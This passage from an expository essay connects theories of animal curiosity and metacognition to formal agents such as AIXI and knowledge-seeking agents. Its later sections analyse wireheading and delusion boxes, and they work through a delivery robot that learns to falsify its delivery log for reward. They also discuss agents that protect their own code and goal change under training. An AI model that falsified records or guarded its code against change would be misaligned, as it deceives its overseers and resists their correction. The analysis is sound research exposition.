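The first premise depends on what it takes to desire something. The manuscript compares curiosity to hunger. Hunger functions to obtain nutrients, and nutrients relieve it, but a hungry animal may want only to eat the thing in front of it. Similarly, curiosity could function to produce knowledge even if a curious animal never represents knowledge as its goal.

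### Curiosity without a desire to know

Philosophers who accept the argument need another account of curiosity. Dennis Whitcomb, Jane Friedman and, at first, Carruthers proposed that curiosity is an attitude to a question. On this view, a monkey that is curious about two boxes is in a state whose content is "which box the food is in". This state makes the monkey search until it forms a belief that answers the question. Whitcomb still classes the state as a desire, while Friedman and Carruthers don't.

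Similarly, the unknown θ in the robot's formula for the value of a trial stands for the possible answers to a question about the lift, and none of those answers is about what the robot knows.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* raises two difficulties for this view. A rat learns a maze gradually and its curiosity fades gradually, but a simple question is either answered or not. If the rat's question were "what is near here?", the first corner it sniffed would answer it. This is less of a problem for the robot, because its probability for each answer can change gradually.

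The other difficulty is what starts the attitude. Fear starts when an animal appraises something as dangerous, so curiosity would seem to start when an animal appraises itself as ignorant, which is again metacognition. Carruthers first replied that ignorance can cause a state without being represented. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader. Neural activity builds up for each possible winner, but each pattern suppresses the other, and neither becomes strong enough to count as a prediction. This failure to predict a winner makes her watch the fight.

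Curiosity often starts almost at once, though, and a brain that relied on such failures would have to wait for some time limit to pass. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers therefore proposed a separate group of neurons that signals ignorance and competes with the groups that represent possible answers. Although this signal represents the animal's ignorance, it has no other function and needs no model of the animal's mind.

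The manuscript's account of curiosity keeps the ignorance signal but not the question. In this account, the signal directly activates investigative movements, such as approaching or sniffing, before the animal makes any decision. The brain predicts the results of these movements and gives them a positive value, which it can weigh against other values. Someone who is both curious about a bear and afraid of it can therefore compare the appeal of watching it with that of running away. Learning is rewarding when it occurs, and the urge to investigate weakens as the ignorance signal weakens.

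### In defence of the desire to know

In *Curious to know*, Haziza defends a more careful version of the usual definition, on which curiosity is an intrinsic desire to come to know something, which other desires may outweigh. Someone who wants to know whether a pharmacy is open, but only so they can collect a prescription, isn't curious, because the desire is purely instrumental. Someone who would die on learning what is in a box can be curious about its contents and still refuse to look.

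Haziza replies that the argument from metacognition relies on uneven standards. If everyday talk is evidence that cats are curious, it is also evidence that they want to look out of the window, which is a desire about their own seeing. If behaviour is the evidence, a person who circled and sniffed a strange object would count as wanting to know what it was.

Both sides also agree that curious animals can somehow detect their own ignorance. Haziza sees no reason to demand a concept of knowledge as well. If an agent can consistently detect whether something is the case, and reliably brings it about when it isn't, the agent can have mental states about it. Rats can do this with their own knowledge, so the third premise would be false.

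This test is easy to pass. A thermostat detects whether a room is warm and turns on the heating when it isn't. Haziza applies the test only to agents, which may exclude thermostats. But the delivery robot would probably pass, since it checks the lift when it is unsure and stops when it has learned enough.

Nagel gives a different defense of the desire to know, comparing curiosity to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain measure the concentration of ions, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. Similarly, in curiosity the brain directly detects only surprise, which it treats as a reward. Surprise is usually a sign that the animal is learning something, and Nagel takes curiosity to aim at gaining knowledge.

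This comparison is very close to the manuscript's comparison with hunger, but the two lead to opposite conclusions. According to the manuscript, a desire to know must contain a representation of knowing, while Nagel thinks the state only has to work to produce knowledge. A designer doesn't have to settle which use of "desire" is right, because a machine that treats surprise as a reward needs the same parts either way.

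Nagel also raises an objection that matters for design. The view that curiosity begins when an animal fails to recognise something does not easily explain why a rat searches its bedding before meeting anything unexpected, or why a sealed envelope can become more tempting each day although it always looks the same. An agent that calculates expected information gain can be drawn to both the bedding and the envelope, because it can estimate what it would learn from places it hasn't looked.

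### Monitoring without self-description

Proust (2019) argues in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* that animals and young children have a form of metacognition that falls short of full self-awareness. This procedural metacognition lets them monitor and control their own thinking without representing it as thinking. The brain uses cues such as how quickly an answer comes and how many rival answers it activates. It learns from past successes and failures which cues predict success, and produces a feeling of confidence or doubt that guides the next decision. Judging oneself to be forgetful, by contrast, takes conceptual metacognition, which requires beliefs about oneself.

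A memory experiment suggests that children aged three and a half can be sensitive to whether they remember something without being able to report it accurately. The children learned pairs of animals and objects, then chose the object that went with each animal. They rated their confidence on a scale of smiley faces, and their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the confident faces when their answers were right.

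### Two readings of the same experiments

The most direct evidence about information-seeking comes from experiments in which food is in one of two places. Carruthers and Williams (2019) report in *Comparative Metacognition* that macaques and apes search before choosing when they don't know which place holds the food, while capuchin monkeys generally don't.

On the metacognitive reading, the monkey realises that it doesn't know where the food is and wants to find out. Carruthers and Williams argue instead that failing to find the answer in memory simply puts the monkey into a state directed at the question of where the food is. They suggest that capuchins fail because they tend to try everything quickly, not because they lack such states.

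A monkey that calculated the value of information would also search only when it hadn't seen where the food went. If the food is worth 1 and a wrong choice 0, a monkey that saw where the food went gets 1 whether or not it looks again, so looking is worth nothing. A monkey that didn't see gives each of the two places a probability of 0.5. It can expect 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it looks first, so looking is worth 0.5 minus the effort. This calculation requires only beliefs about the food, so the experiment can't show that monkeys represent their own ignorance, though it doesn't rule that out.

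The expected value of information doesn't explain why animals also want information they can't use. Nagel reports that rhesus monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn useless facts about the outcomes of gambles. They gave up more when the odds were closer to even, in proportion to the information they gained. But this preference doesn't require self-awareness, because an animal could work out how uncertain a gamble is from its beliefs about the gamble.

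The two sides disagree more sharply about a chimpanzee experiment by Beran and colleagues (2015). The chimpanzees picked out a picture they had seen earlier on a computer screen. A correct answer sent food to a dispenser some distance away, and they lost the food if they didn't reach it in time. If they waited for the sound that announced the food, they could still get there in time, but only with much more effort. They tended to set off early when they had answered correctly and to stay put when they hadn't.

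Proust concludes that the chimpanzees combined their own confidence with the risk of losing the food. Carruthers and Williams reply that a chimpanzee only has to judge that the picture it touched is the one that was on the screen before. It needs a memory to make that judgement, but it doesn't need to be aware of having one.

Proust's best evidence for an internal signal is an experiment in which Kepecs and Mainen had rats identify the main component in a mixture of two odours. The reward for a correct choice came several seconds later, and in the meantime the rats could give up and start again. Even when the mixture was the same, the rats were more willing to wait after a correct choice than after a wrong one, so they weren't simply responding to the smell. About 20% of the neurons in one part of the frontal cortex predicted whether a choice would prove correct.

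This is strong evidence against the idea that the rats had only learned to associate each odour with a reward, but weaker evidence against Carruthers and Williams, who also reject explanations by simple association. A signal that a choice has a 60% chance of being right could be confidence in one's own judgement or an estimate of the risk in choosing that option. The rats would behave the same way in either case.

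Carruthers and Williams also cite a study by Nicholson and colleagues of adults, some of them autistic. In one task, participants could skip hard trials, as in experiments with monkeys. In another, they reported how confident they were in their answers. If both tasks drew on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping hard trials but worse at reporting confidence.

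Carruthers and Williams take this as evidence that the task modelled on monkey experiments doesn't measure metacognition. But Proust's theory would also predict it, if skipping relies on procedural metacognition and reporting relies on conceptual metacognition. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there might be two separate abilities, though they see little reason to believe it. Further evidence that the abilities are separate won't settle whether the simpler one should be called "metacognition".

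### Which machines would count as curious

On Haziza's definition, the delivery robot isn't curious, because it seeks information only to improve deliveries. Nagel's view implies the same. Nagel calls AlphaZero completely incurious, although the program gained a great deal of knowledge by teaching itself superhuman chess from only wins and losses. In Soares's terms, the robot shows curious behaviour without a curiosity drive.

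Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, a draft paper, uses "curiosity" more broadly, for the state of anyone for whom a question has arisen, including someone who wants the answer only for some other purpose. In that sense the robot could count as curious about the lift. Applied to machines, the definitions suggest these answers:

| Account | Is a value-of-information calculator curious? | Is an error signal a self-model? |
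|---|---|---|
| Haziza's desire to know | No, its interest in knowledge is instrumental | It may represent the agent's knowledge, but needs no concept of knowledge |
| Nagel's desire to know | No, learning is not a reward in itself | No, it is a marker of knowledge gain |
| Attitude to a question, in Friedman's broad sense | Yes, if the calculation amounts to having a question | No, it only prompts the question |
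| Carruthers's later account | No, it investigates after calculating, without an urge | No, although it represents ignorance |
| Procedural metacognition | The theory concerns monitoring, not curiosity | No, but it can be part of self-monitoring |

None of these accounts requires a separate self-model for curiosity. Carruthers's later account comes closest, because it gives the ignorance signal its own group of neurons. By the standard used for the delivery robot, that group is a separate component containing a very small model of the agent's competence, although Carruthers wouldn't call it a model.

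Proust's theory also distinguishes having a separate component for self-evaluation from basing that evaluation on the agent's own processing, two properties that engineers can easily confuse. She adopts Robert Hampton's tests, which exclude behaviour that an animal could produce by associating cues in its surroundings with success or failure. Haber and colleagues' self-model is a separate component, but it could learn simply that objects in its camera view lead to large errors, and an animal that relied on such cues would fail Hampton's tests. Disagreement among several world models needs no separate component, but it arises from the agent's processing and so resembles the signals Proust describes. A competence estimator that reads the agent's internal representations has both properties.

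### Inquiring and being informed

A machine could also get its information without looking for it. Friedman imagines a man called Chip, whose brain implant detects when he becomes curious about something and gives him the answer a moment later. The implant never makes a mistake. So he never looks outside to check the weather, searches his memory for a name or asks his friends how they are. Friedman argues that Chip is curious and knows a great deal but never inquires, and that his life is worse for it.

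Chip's friend Bud has a wearable device instead. He asks it every question aloud and believes every answer. Friedman counts this as inquiry, but only just, because Bud never investigates the world directly, asks other people anything or works anything out for himself. She doesn't think his life is much better than Chip's.

An answer has the same expected value of information whether the robot finds it by inquiring or is told it. Learning whether the lift gives it priority is worth 0.12 per delivery, whether the robot runs a test that settles the matter or a technician tells it, so it should choose whichever takes less time. Friedman accepts this reasoning when only the answer matters. A game-show contestant who can win a million dollars by saying how many jellybeans are in a vat should ask the man who filled it rather than count them. But she holds that inquiring is also valuable in itself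 and contributes to human well-being. A robot whose only goal is making deliveries would lose none of that value by being told.

Some of what Chip misses could still matter to the robot. His implant answers only the questions that occur to him, and he has little reason to look around for new ones. A robot that always asked the technician for directions might never notice a shortcut. Friedman also cites arguments that some kinds of understanding come only from reasoning a problem through. And being told how to open the fire door wouldn't give the robot the skill that practice would.

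The calculation can include these differences because they affect what the robot will later believe or be able to do. If a device could also supply the skills and understanding and point out every shortcut, a robot that valued only deliveries would have no reason to investigate anything itself.

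## When the learner can be damaged or altered

Until now, the worst a trial of the lift could do was waste time or mislead the robot, but lift doors can also crush a robot. Suppose the robot gives priority a probability of 0.4 and has ten deliveries left, all of which it will make by one route without learning anything more. A trial run raises its expected number of on-time deliveries from 6 to 6.54, so the trial is worth 0.54 deliveries.

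Now suppose that the trial also has a probability *d* of breaking the robot for good, in which case it delivers nothing. The trial is worth taking only if

(1 − d) × 6.54 > 6,

which means that *d* must be below 0.54 ÷ 6.54, or about 8.3%. A thousand remaining deliveries would give the same limit, because the gain from the trial and the loss from a breakdown both grow with the number of deliveries.

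| Risk of breakdown | True value of the trial | Value according to a robot that can't represent breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 20% | −0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% | −2.73 | 0.54 |

The robot in the right-hand column does its arithmetic correctly, but it considers only two outcomes, a successful trial and a failed one. It assumes it will still be there to choose a route after either, so it takes the trial however risky it is.

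### AIXI and the agent outside the world

AIXI makes this assumption in its purest form. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter combines decision theory, which needs known probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies them when the environment is unknown. At each step AIXI receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It chooses the action

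a<sub>t</sub> = argmax<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) ξ(o<sub>1:m</sub> r<sub>1:m</sub> | a<sub>1:m</sub>),

where *m* is the last step that counts and "argmax" means the action that gives the largest value. The prediction ξ is a weighted sum over every computable environment ν:

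ξ = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> ν.

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν, so a 10-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. "Max" and "Σ" alternate as they do in the robot's plan for the lift, but with every computable world in place of two possible settings. AIXI gets no bonus for novelty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores only when exploring is likely to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

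Each ν takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, but nothing in ν can alter the row of "max" signs that selects the later actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its code. AIXI also can't exactly represent a world that contains a second AIXI. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), such a world falls outside the class of environments AIXI considers, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

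Knowledge-seeking agents keep this framework and replace the reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes one whose only goal is to explore its world in an optimal way. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give such an agent the utility

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history *h*. The agent counts this utility only at a fixed distance into the future. If it starts with sixteen equally likely worlds and rules out twelve, its utility rises from −1 to −0.25.

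Two later definitions measure the gain in bits:

- **Entropy-seeking value** is E[ −log<sub>2</sub> ξ(h) ], the average improbability of what the agent will observe.
- **Information-seeking value** is E[ D( w(· | h) ‖ w ) ], the average distance between the agent's later beliefs *w*(· | *h*) about which environment it is in and its present beliefs *w*.

The information-seeking version comes from Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two values coincide when every possible environment is deterministic, but that noise distracts the entropy-seeker, which is the noisy-TV problem again. Neither definition has a term for damage to the agent.

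### Breakdown as a missing observation

AIXI can still take account of its own end in a limited way. The environments in its sum may assign probabilities that add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall,

L = 1 − Σ<sub>o,r</sub> ν(o, r | h, a),

as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If a model gives the successful and failed trials a combined probability of 0.95, it implies a 5% risk of breakdown. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. It can therefore avoid death without any explicit representation of death.

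The 8.3% calculation works in the same way, since a broken robot adds nothing to the total. The result therefore depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Suppose the designer scores each late delivery −1 and each on-time delivery 0. The robot can expect −4 without the trial and −3.46 after it. If a breakdown ends the scoring, the expected score of the trial is (1 − d) × (−3.46), which improves as the risk rises, and the robot would do best to break itself immediately. The designer can fix this by counting every undelivered parcel as late. A breakdown then scores −10, and the limit on the risk is 8.3% again.

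Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action with a nonzero value. They prove that the agent avoids an action that causes certain, immediate death if its rewards are bounded and never negative, and seeks such an action if its rewards are negative.

An agent that doesn't know the risk has a further problem, because it can observe only its own survival. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that each ride in the lift is perfectly safe or has a 10% chance of destroying it, so it estimates the risk at 5%. If it survives twenty rides, its estimate falls to about 1.1%, even if the lift is dangerous. Only about 12% of robots would survive twenty rides in the dangerous lift, but every survivor would have the same low estimate. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it follows falls towards zero whatever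 the true danger, although it may still believe that other actions would kill it.

The robot can get a better estimate from a manual or from records of other robots. This is the main point of a reply in the forum discussion *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. The reply argues that accidental self-damage threatens any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its world. That is right, but even from a detailed manual, AIXI couldn't learn that a blow might leave it running with different rules for choosing.

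### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that some demands on a learner make its destruction almost unavoidable. They consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment, with probability 1,

V\*(h) − V<sup>π</sup>(h) → 0.

V<sup>π</sup>(h) is the agent's expected reward from following its policy π after history *h*, and V\*(h) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from that point on. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because it is compared only with the best policy available inside the trap.

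Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption. It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal powers in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself.

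The proof starts with an agent that tries a plan seven times and then gives it up for good, although the chance to try it keeps returning. Some computable world looks identical so far but would give maximal reward forever after the eighth attempt. In that world the agent would fall permanently short of the optimum, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every computable plan forever. If some plan has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

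A weaker standard requires only that the average shortfall goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, if an agent meets this standard, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An agent that uses posterior sampling over all computable environments meets the weaker standard. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), meets the stronger one if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information, so measuring curiosity in bits doesn't protect it.

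The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but with a prior probability of one half it gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is higher than the safe action's 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what endless exploration leads to.

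Like AIXI, a robot driven by expected value of information stops exploring when learning is no longer useful. This prevents only pointless exploration, so if the robot's model omits breakdown, it can still destroy itself on a trial that appears worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's planning horizon is bounded and that the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible. Safety depends on the mentor. If a technician steers the robot into the lift for its first ride, the technician, rather than the robot, needs to know which rides are dangerous.

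### Corrupting its own inputs

A robot can also interfere with its own evidence. Suppose the dispatch software rewards it for deliveries that the log records as on time. If the robot spends an hour reading the maintenance manual, it has an even chance of learning how to make the log record every delivery as on time. Over ten deliveries, that information is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 extra deliveries recorded as on time, far more than the 0.54 from testing the lift. The robot therefore chooses to learn how to falsify the log, even though the calculation of information value is correct.

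Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and which the agent can program to change its observations. They consider idealised agents that have learned enough to suspect that the box exists, and they assume that the rest of the world has no access to the box's program. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

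| What the agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set the reward signal to its maximum |
| A goal defined by its observations | Yes | It can produce the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the environment | No | Its own program tells it nothing new about the world outside |

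The argument about reward implies a threshold probability above which the agent will use the box. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it would get without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is then 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × *r* + (1 − P). The threshold is therefore at most 1 ÷ (2 − *r*), or about 74% for a robot that averages 0.654 without the box.

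The statement about knowledge-seekers covers an ideal agent that already has full information about its environment, and Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives the intuition that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked. The argument is weaker for an entropy-seeker in a noisy world, because if its box could generate random static, that would count as a limitless supply of improbable observations.

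A designer can avoid the problem without making the robot a knowledge-seeker. In the formula for the lift, u(a, θ) depends on the world and not on the log, so the robot gains nothing by altering the log. Bill Hibbard proposes utility functions of this kind, which score the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he concedes that the agent then needs an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

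Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They assume that the code can only stay as it is or become that of a "simpleton" that always does the same thing, and that the box can raise the reward without hiding other information. Under these restrictive conditions, an ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because once it controls its own reward, its only danger is losing that control. A knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code to keep learning, but it learns nothing by merely surviving, so it still has a reason to investigate.

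### When training changes goals or ways of learning

Everyday training also rewrites an agent. In a neural network, fitting a new set of examples changes parameters that may affect which outcomes the agent pursues and how it responds to later evidence. The formula for practice already allowed for a change in skill. To allow for these other changes, a designer can write

Value(e) = Σ<sub>o</sub> p(o | e) Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>e</sub>(a | o) Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ | o, e) u<sub>e</sub>(a, θ) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ) u(a, θ).

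Here p<sub>e</sub>(a | o) is the probability that the agent will choose action *a* after training has altered the agent. The utility u<sub>e</sub> measures how well that action would then serve the agent's *present* goals.

Suppose a set of driving examples would raise the robot's success rate on the ramp from 0.6 to 0.7, which is worth one extra on-time delivery in ten. The examples come from a fleet that prizes low battery use. With probability *g*, training on them will leave the robot caring about its battery more than about punctuality, and it will then crawl along and deliver only 20% of parcels on time. The training is worth

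10 × [0.7(1 − g) + 0.2g] − 6 = 1 − 5g,

which is negative if *g* is above 20%. A measure of information gain would ignore *g* altogether. The ordinary value-of-information formula ignores it too, because its "max" assumes that the later robot will choose what the present robot would want.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes more generally that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. A robot that judged the training by the goals it would have afterwards might welcome the change, because its battery would satisfy those goals very well.

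A change that impairs an agent's learning reduces the value of each later opportunity to learn. Suppose the same training doesn't affect punctuality but makes the robot misread 20% of failed trials. Each later trial like the one in the lift, followed by ten deliveries, is then worth about 0.23 less. If the robot expects to run five of them, it loses about 1.14 on-time deliveries, more than it gains from the training. Memory loss also reduces the value of a trial. If there is a 30% chance that a technician will wipe the trial's result before the robot uses it, the trial is worth 0.38 instead of 0.54. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that when the environment can modify an agent's memory, in some environments only an agent that behaves randomly can be optimal.

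A change that ends the agent's learning may even be worth accepting. In a thought experiment called the *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent is offered an enormous reward for making itself permanently unable to act. The robot expects six on-time deliveries, so an offer worth twenty would be better. If a false offer would bring nothing, the robot should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 30% likely to be genuine.

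These sums are easy, but *g* is hard to estimate. The robot can test the lift and count successes, but it can't safely adopt new goals to see how they turn out, because the altered robot would be the one evaluating the experiment. An engineer could train a copy with the new goals and watch it from outside.

### The machine as one more object

An obvious reply is that a separate self-model seems unnecessary, because a robot is a physical thing and a world model can represent physical things. The world model can include the robot alongside the lift and the ramp, with a probability that the doors will crush it.

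The 8.3% calculation supports the reply, since it needed only one more outcome and one more number. Orseau and Ring take the idea to its limit by having the environment compute the agent. Write π<sub>t</sub> for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time *t*. The value of an initial program is then

V(π<sub><t</sub>) = Σ<sub>π<sub>t</sub></sub> ρ(π<sub>t</sub> | π<sub><t</sub>) [ γ<sub>t</sub> u(π<sub>1:t</sub>) + V(π<sub>1:t</sub>) ],

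where ρ predicts how the world will change the agent and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight on utility at that time. There are no "max" signs for later actions. The only choice is the designer's choice of the starting program, whose length has a limit. In one of their examples the world is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in the agent, its "heart", stays intact. Patterns that drift in from elsewhere can destroy the heart, so the best program must dodge them. Orseau and Ring note that the program need not represent this utility function at all. The specification refers to the agent's body, but the agent may contain no description of it. The price of this generality is that the equation says little about how to build anything, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* doubts that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

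A more direct way to treat the agent as part of the world is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations, a variant called joint AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers a simple world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. It proves that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI's model never learns this reliably, although AIXI's ordinary model does. An adversary has to pick the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself. With a standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI's model does learn any deterministic computable world. Including the agent's behaviour in the world model is therefore possible, but it can make the model fail at predictions that were easy before.

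For the delivery robot, the reply holds only if the planner treats damage to this one object as the end of its own options, or as a change in how it will choose. Otherwise, the world model could correctly predict that the doors will crush "the grey robot on floor two" while the planner continues to schedule that robot's afternoon deliveries. The link between the object and the planner is a fact about the agent, which the description of the object doesn't include. It may be a single line of code, so it hardly counts as a separate component.

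An agent that reasons about its own successors also faces a logical limit. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers agents that modify themselves only after proving that the change is acceptable. Such an agent becomes inconsistent if its reasoning about its successors is too powerful, and rejects obviously good changes if that reasoning is too weak. A robot that only needs to estimate the odds of its arm being crushed can avoid this problem by using rough probabilities.

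### Robots that learn their own bodies

Roboticists have built models of the machine as an object for two decades. *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, describes a four-legged robot that began without a model of how its parts fitted together. It kept several candidate models of its body, each consistent with its sensor readings so far, and chose the next movement for which their predictions differed most. It used the best model to work out how to walk. After the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and found a new gait. Later work, such as *Reconfigurable Robot Identification from Motion Data* (2024), cites the paper.

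This applies the method of disagreement among several world models to the body. Suppose the delivery robot starts to miss door handles after a knock and assigns equal probability to two explanations: its arm is bent, or its camera has shifted. Lifting the arm provides no information about which is true if both explanations predict the same image, but swinging it sideways provides one bit if they predict different images.

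A test movement can make a robot's damage worse. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids random test movements for this reason. Its robot walks with its normal gait, records the motion of its main body, and compares the recording with simulations of probable kinds of damage. This is less risky, but the robot can't choose the most informative movement.

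More recent systems learn body models from camera images. The robot arm in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) can detect that something is wrong. After researchers bent one of its parts, it retrained its model on new data until the model's predictions fitted the deformed shape. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that existing methods like this perform significantly worse when images are noisy or backgrounds are cluttered, but that filtering the images and separating the robot from its background restored most of the performance.

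Some of these systems assume the robot already knows which body in the picture is its own. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a humanoid that identifies its own body as the one that moves in response to its commands. The robot learns the link between object and planner from experience, at least for movement.

A robot can recover from damage without a dedicated body model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts such models with methods that search directly for a policy that works, without first finding out what has happened to the body. Those methods often rely on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the intact one, while self-modelling can handle very large changes. A body model also lets engineers keep using general-purpose methods for control and navigation. But keeping that model separate is again an engineering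 choice, and in a robot that walks alone across a bare floor, the body model is nearly the whole world model anyway.

Most of these models describe where the robot's parts are and how they move. They help the robot notice and compensate for a bent arm, but they don't predict how much force the arm can take before it bends. The delivery robot would need that prediction, or a record of what the lift has done to other robots, to decide whether its risk is below 8.3%.

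## Control over the world and the choice of goals

A robot could choose its training activities well, allow for the risk that the lift will crush it, and still lack things that people expect of an agent. It might have no interest in influencing the building beyond delivering parcels. It might credit itself with effects that something else caused. And its goals would come from its designer. A designer might hope to fix any of these shortcomings by adding a self-model, even if the value-of-information calculation works without one.

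### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe later:

E = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; O) = max<sub>p(a)</sub> [ H(O) − H(O | A) ].

A is the agent's next action or series of actions, O is what it observes afterwards, and p(a) is the probability with which it picks each action. H(O) measures the variety of the observations, and H(O | A) measures how uncertain they remain once the action is known. Kiefer accordingly describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. If each action fully determines its outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes.

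Suppose the robot is in a room with two doors, and it already knows the room and the corridors on either side perfectly. A wedge holds each door open, and a door without its wedge will lock for good. With its next move the robot can go east, go west or stay, so its empowerment over where it will be is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. With one door locked it would be 1 bit. Information gain gives the robot no reason to leave the wedges alone, because it learns nothing whether the doors are open or locked. If someone slips a card under the west wedge, and its hidden side is equally likely to be plain red or plain black, information gain even favours locking the door:

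| Robot's choice | Information gain | Empowerment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both wedges in place | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Pull out the east wedge | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Pull out the west wedge and see the card's colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Expected utility can also favour the open door. Suppose tomorrow's first parcel will go west with probability 0.3 and east otherwise, and the robot will find out which in the morning. If a westbound parcel will be on time when the west door is open and late when it is locked, keeping that door open is worth 0.3 on-time deliveries. A robot that plans ahead computes this value without a bonus for control. If no parcel ever goes west, the open door is worth nothing to that robot, but it still adds 0.58 bits of empowerment.

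Empowerment avoids the noisy-TV problem. A coin toss has two possible results, but the robot can't choose between them, so the toss adds no empowerment. But empowerment also draws the robot to things that are easy to control and of no use. A panel of eight light switches lets the robot produce 256 patterns in eight moves, which is 8 bits of empowerment, far more than the doors offer.

Empowerment also rewards skill, which information gain doesn't. Suppose the robot can either push the fire door or stay put, and knows that a push succeeds 60% of the time. Its empowerment over which side of the door it ends up on is about 0.41 bits. Practice that raises the success rate to 80% increases this to about 0.62 bits, even if the robot knew in advance exactly how much it would improve. A crushed robot can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that seeks empowerment therefore has a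 reason to avoid damage, as long as its world model includes the possibility of being damaged.

Kiefer compares empowerment with a related proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent seeks variety in its actions and in the states that follow them. The variety in states can include variety that the agent doesn't control. If the designer gives such variety a positive weight, the agent has a reason to keep tossing a coin.

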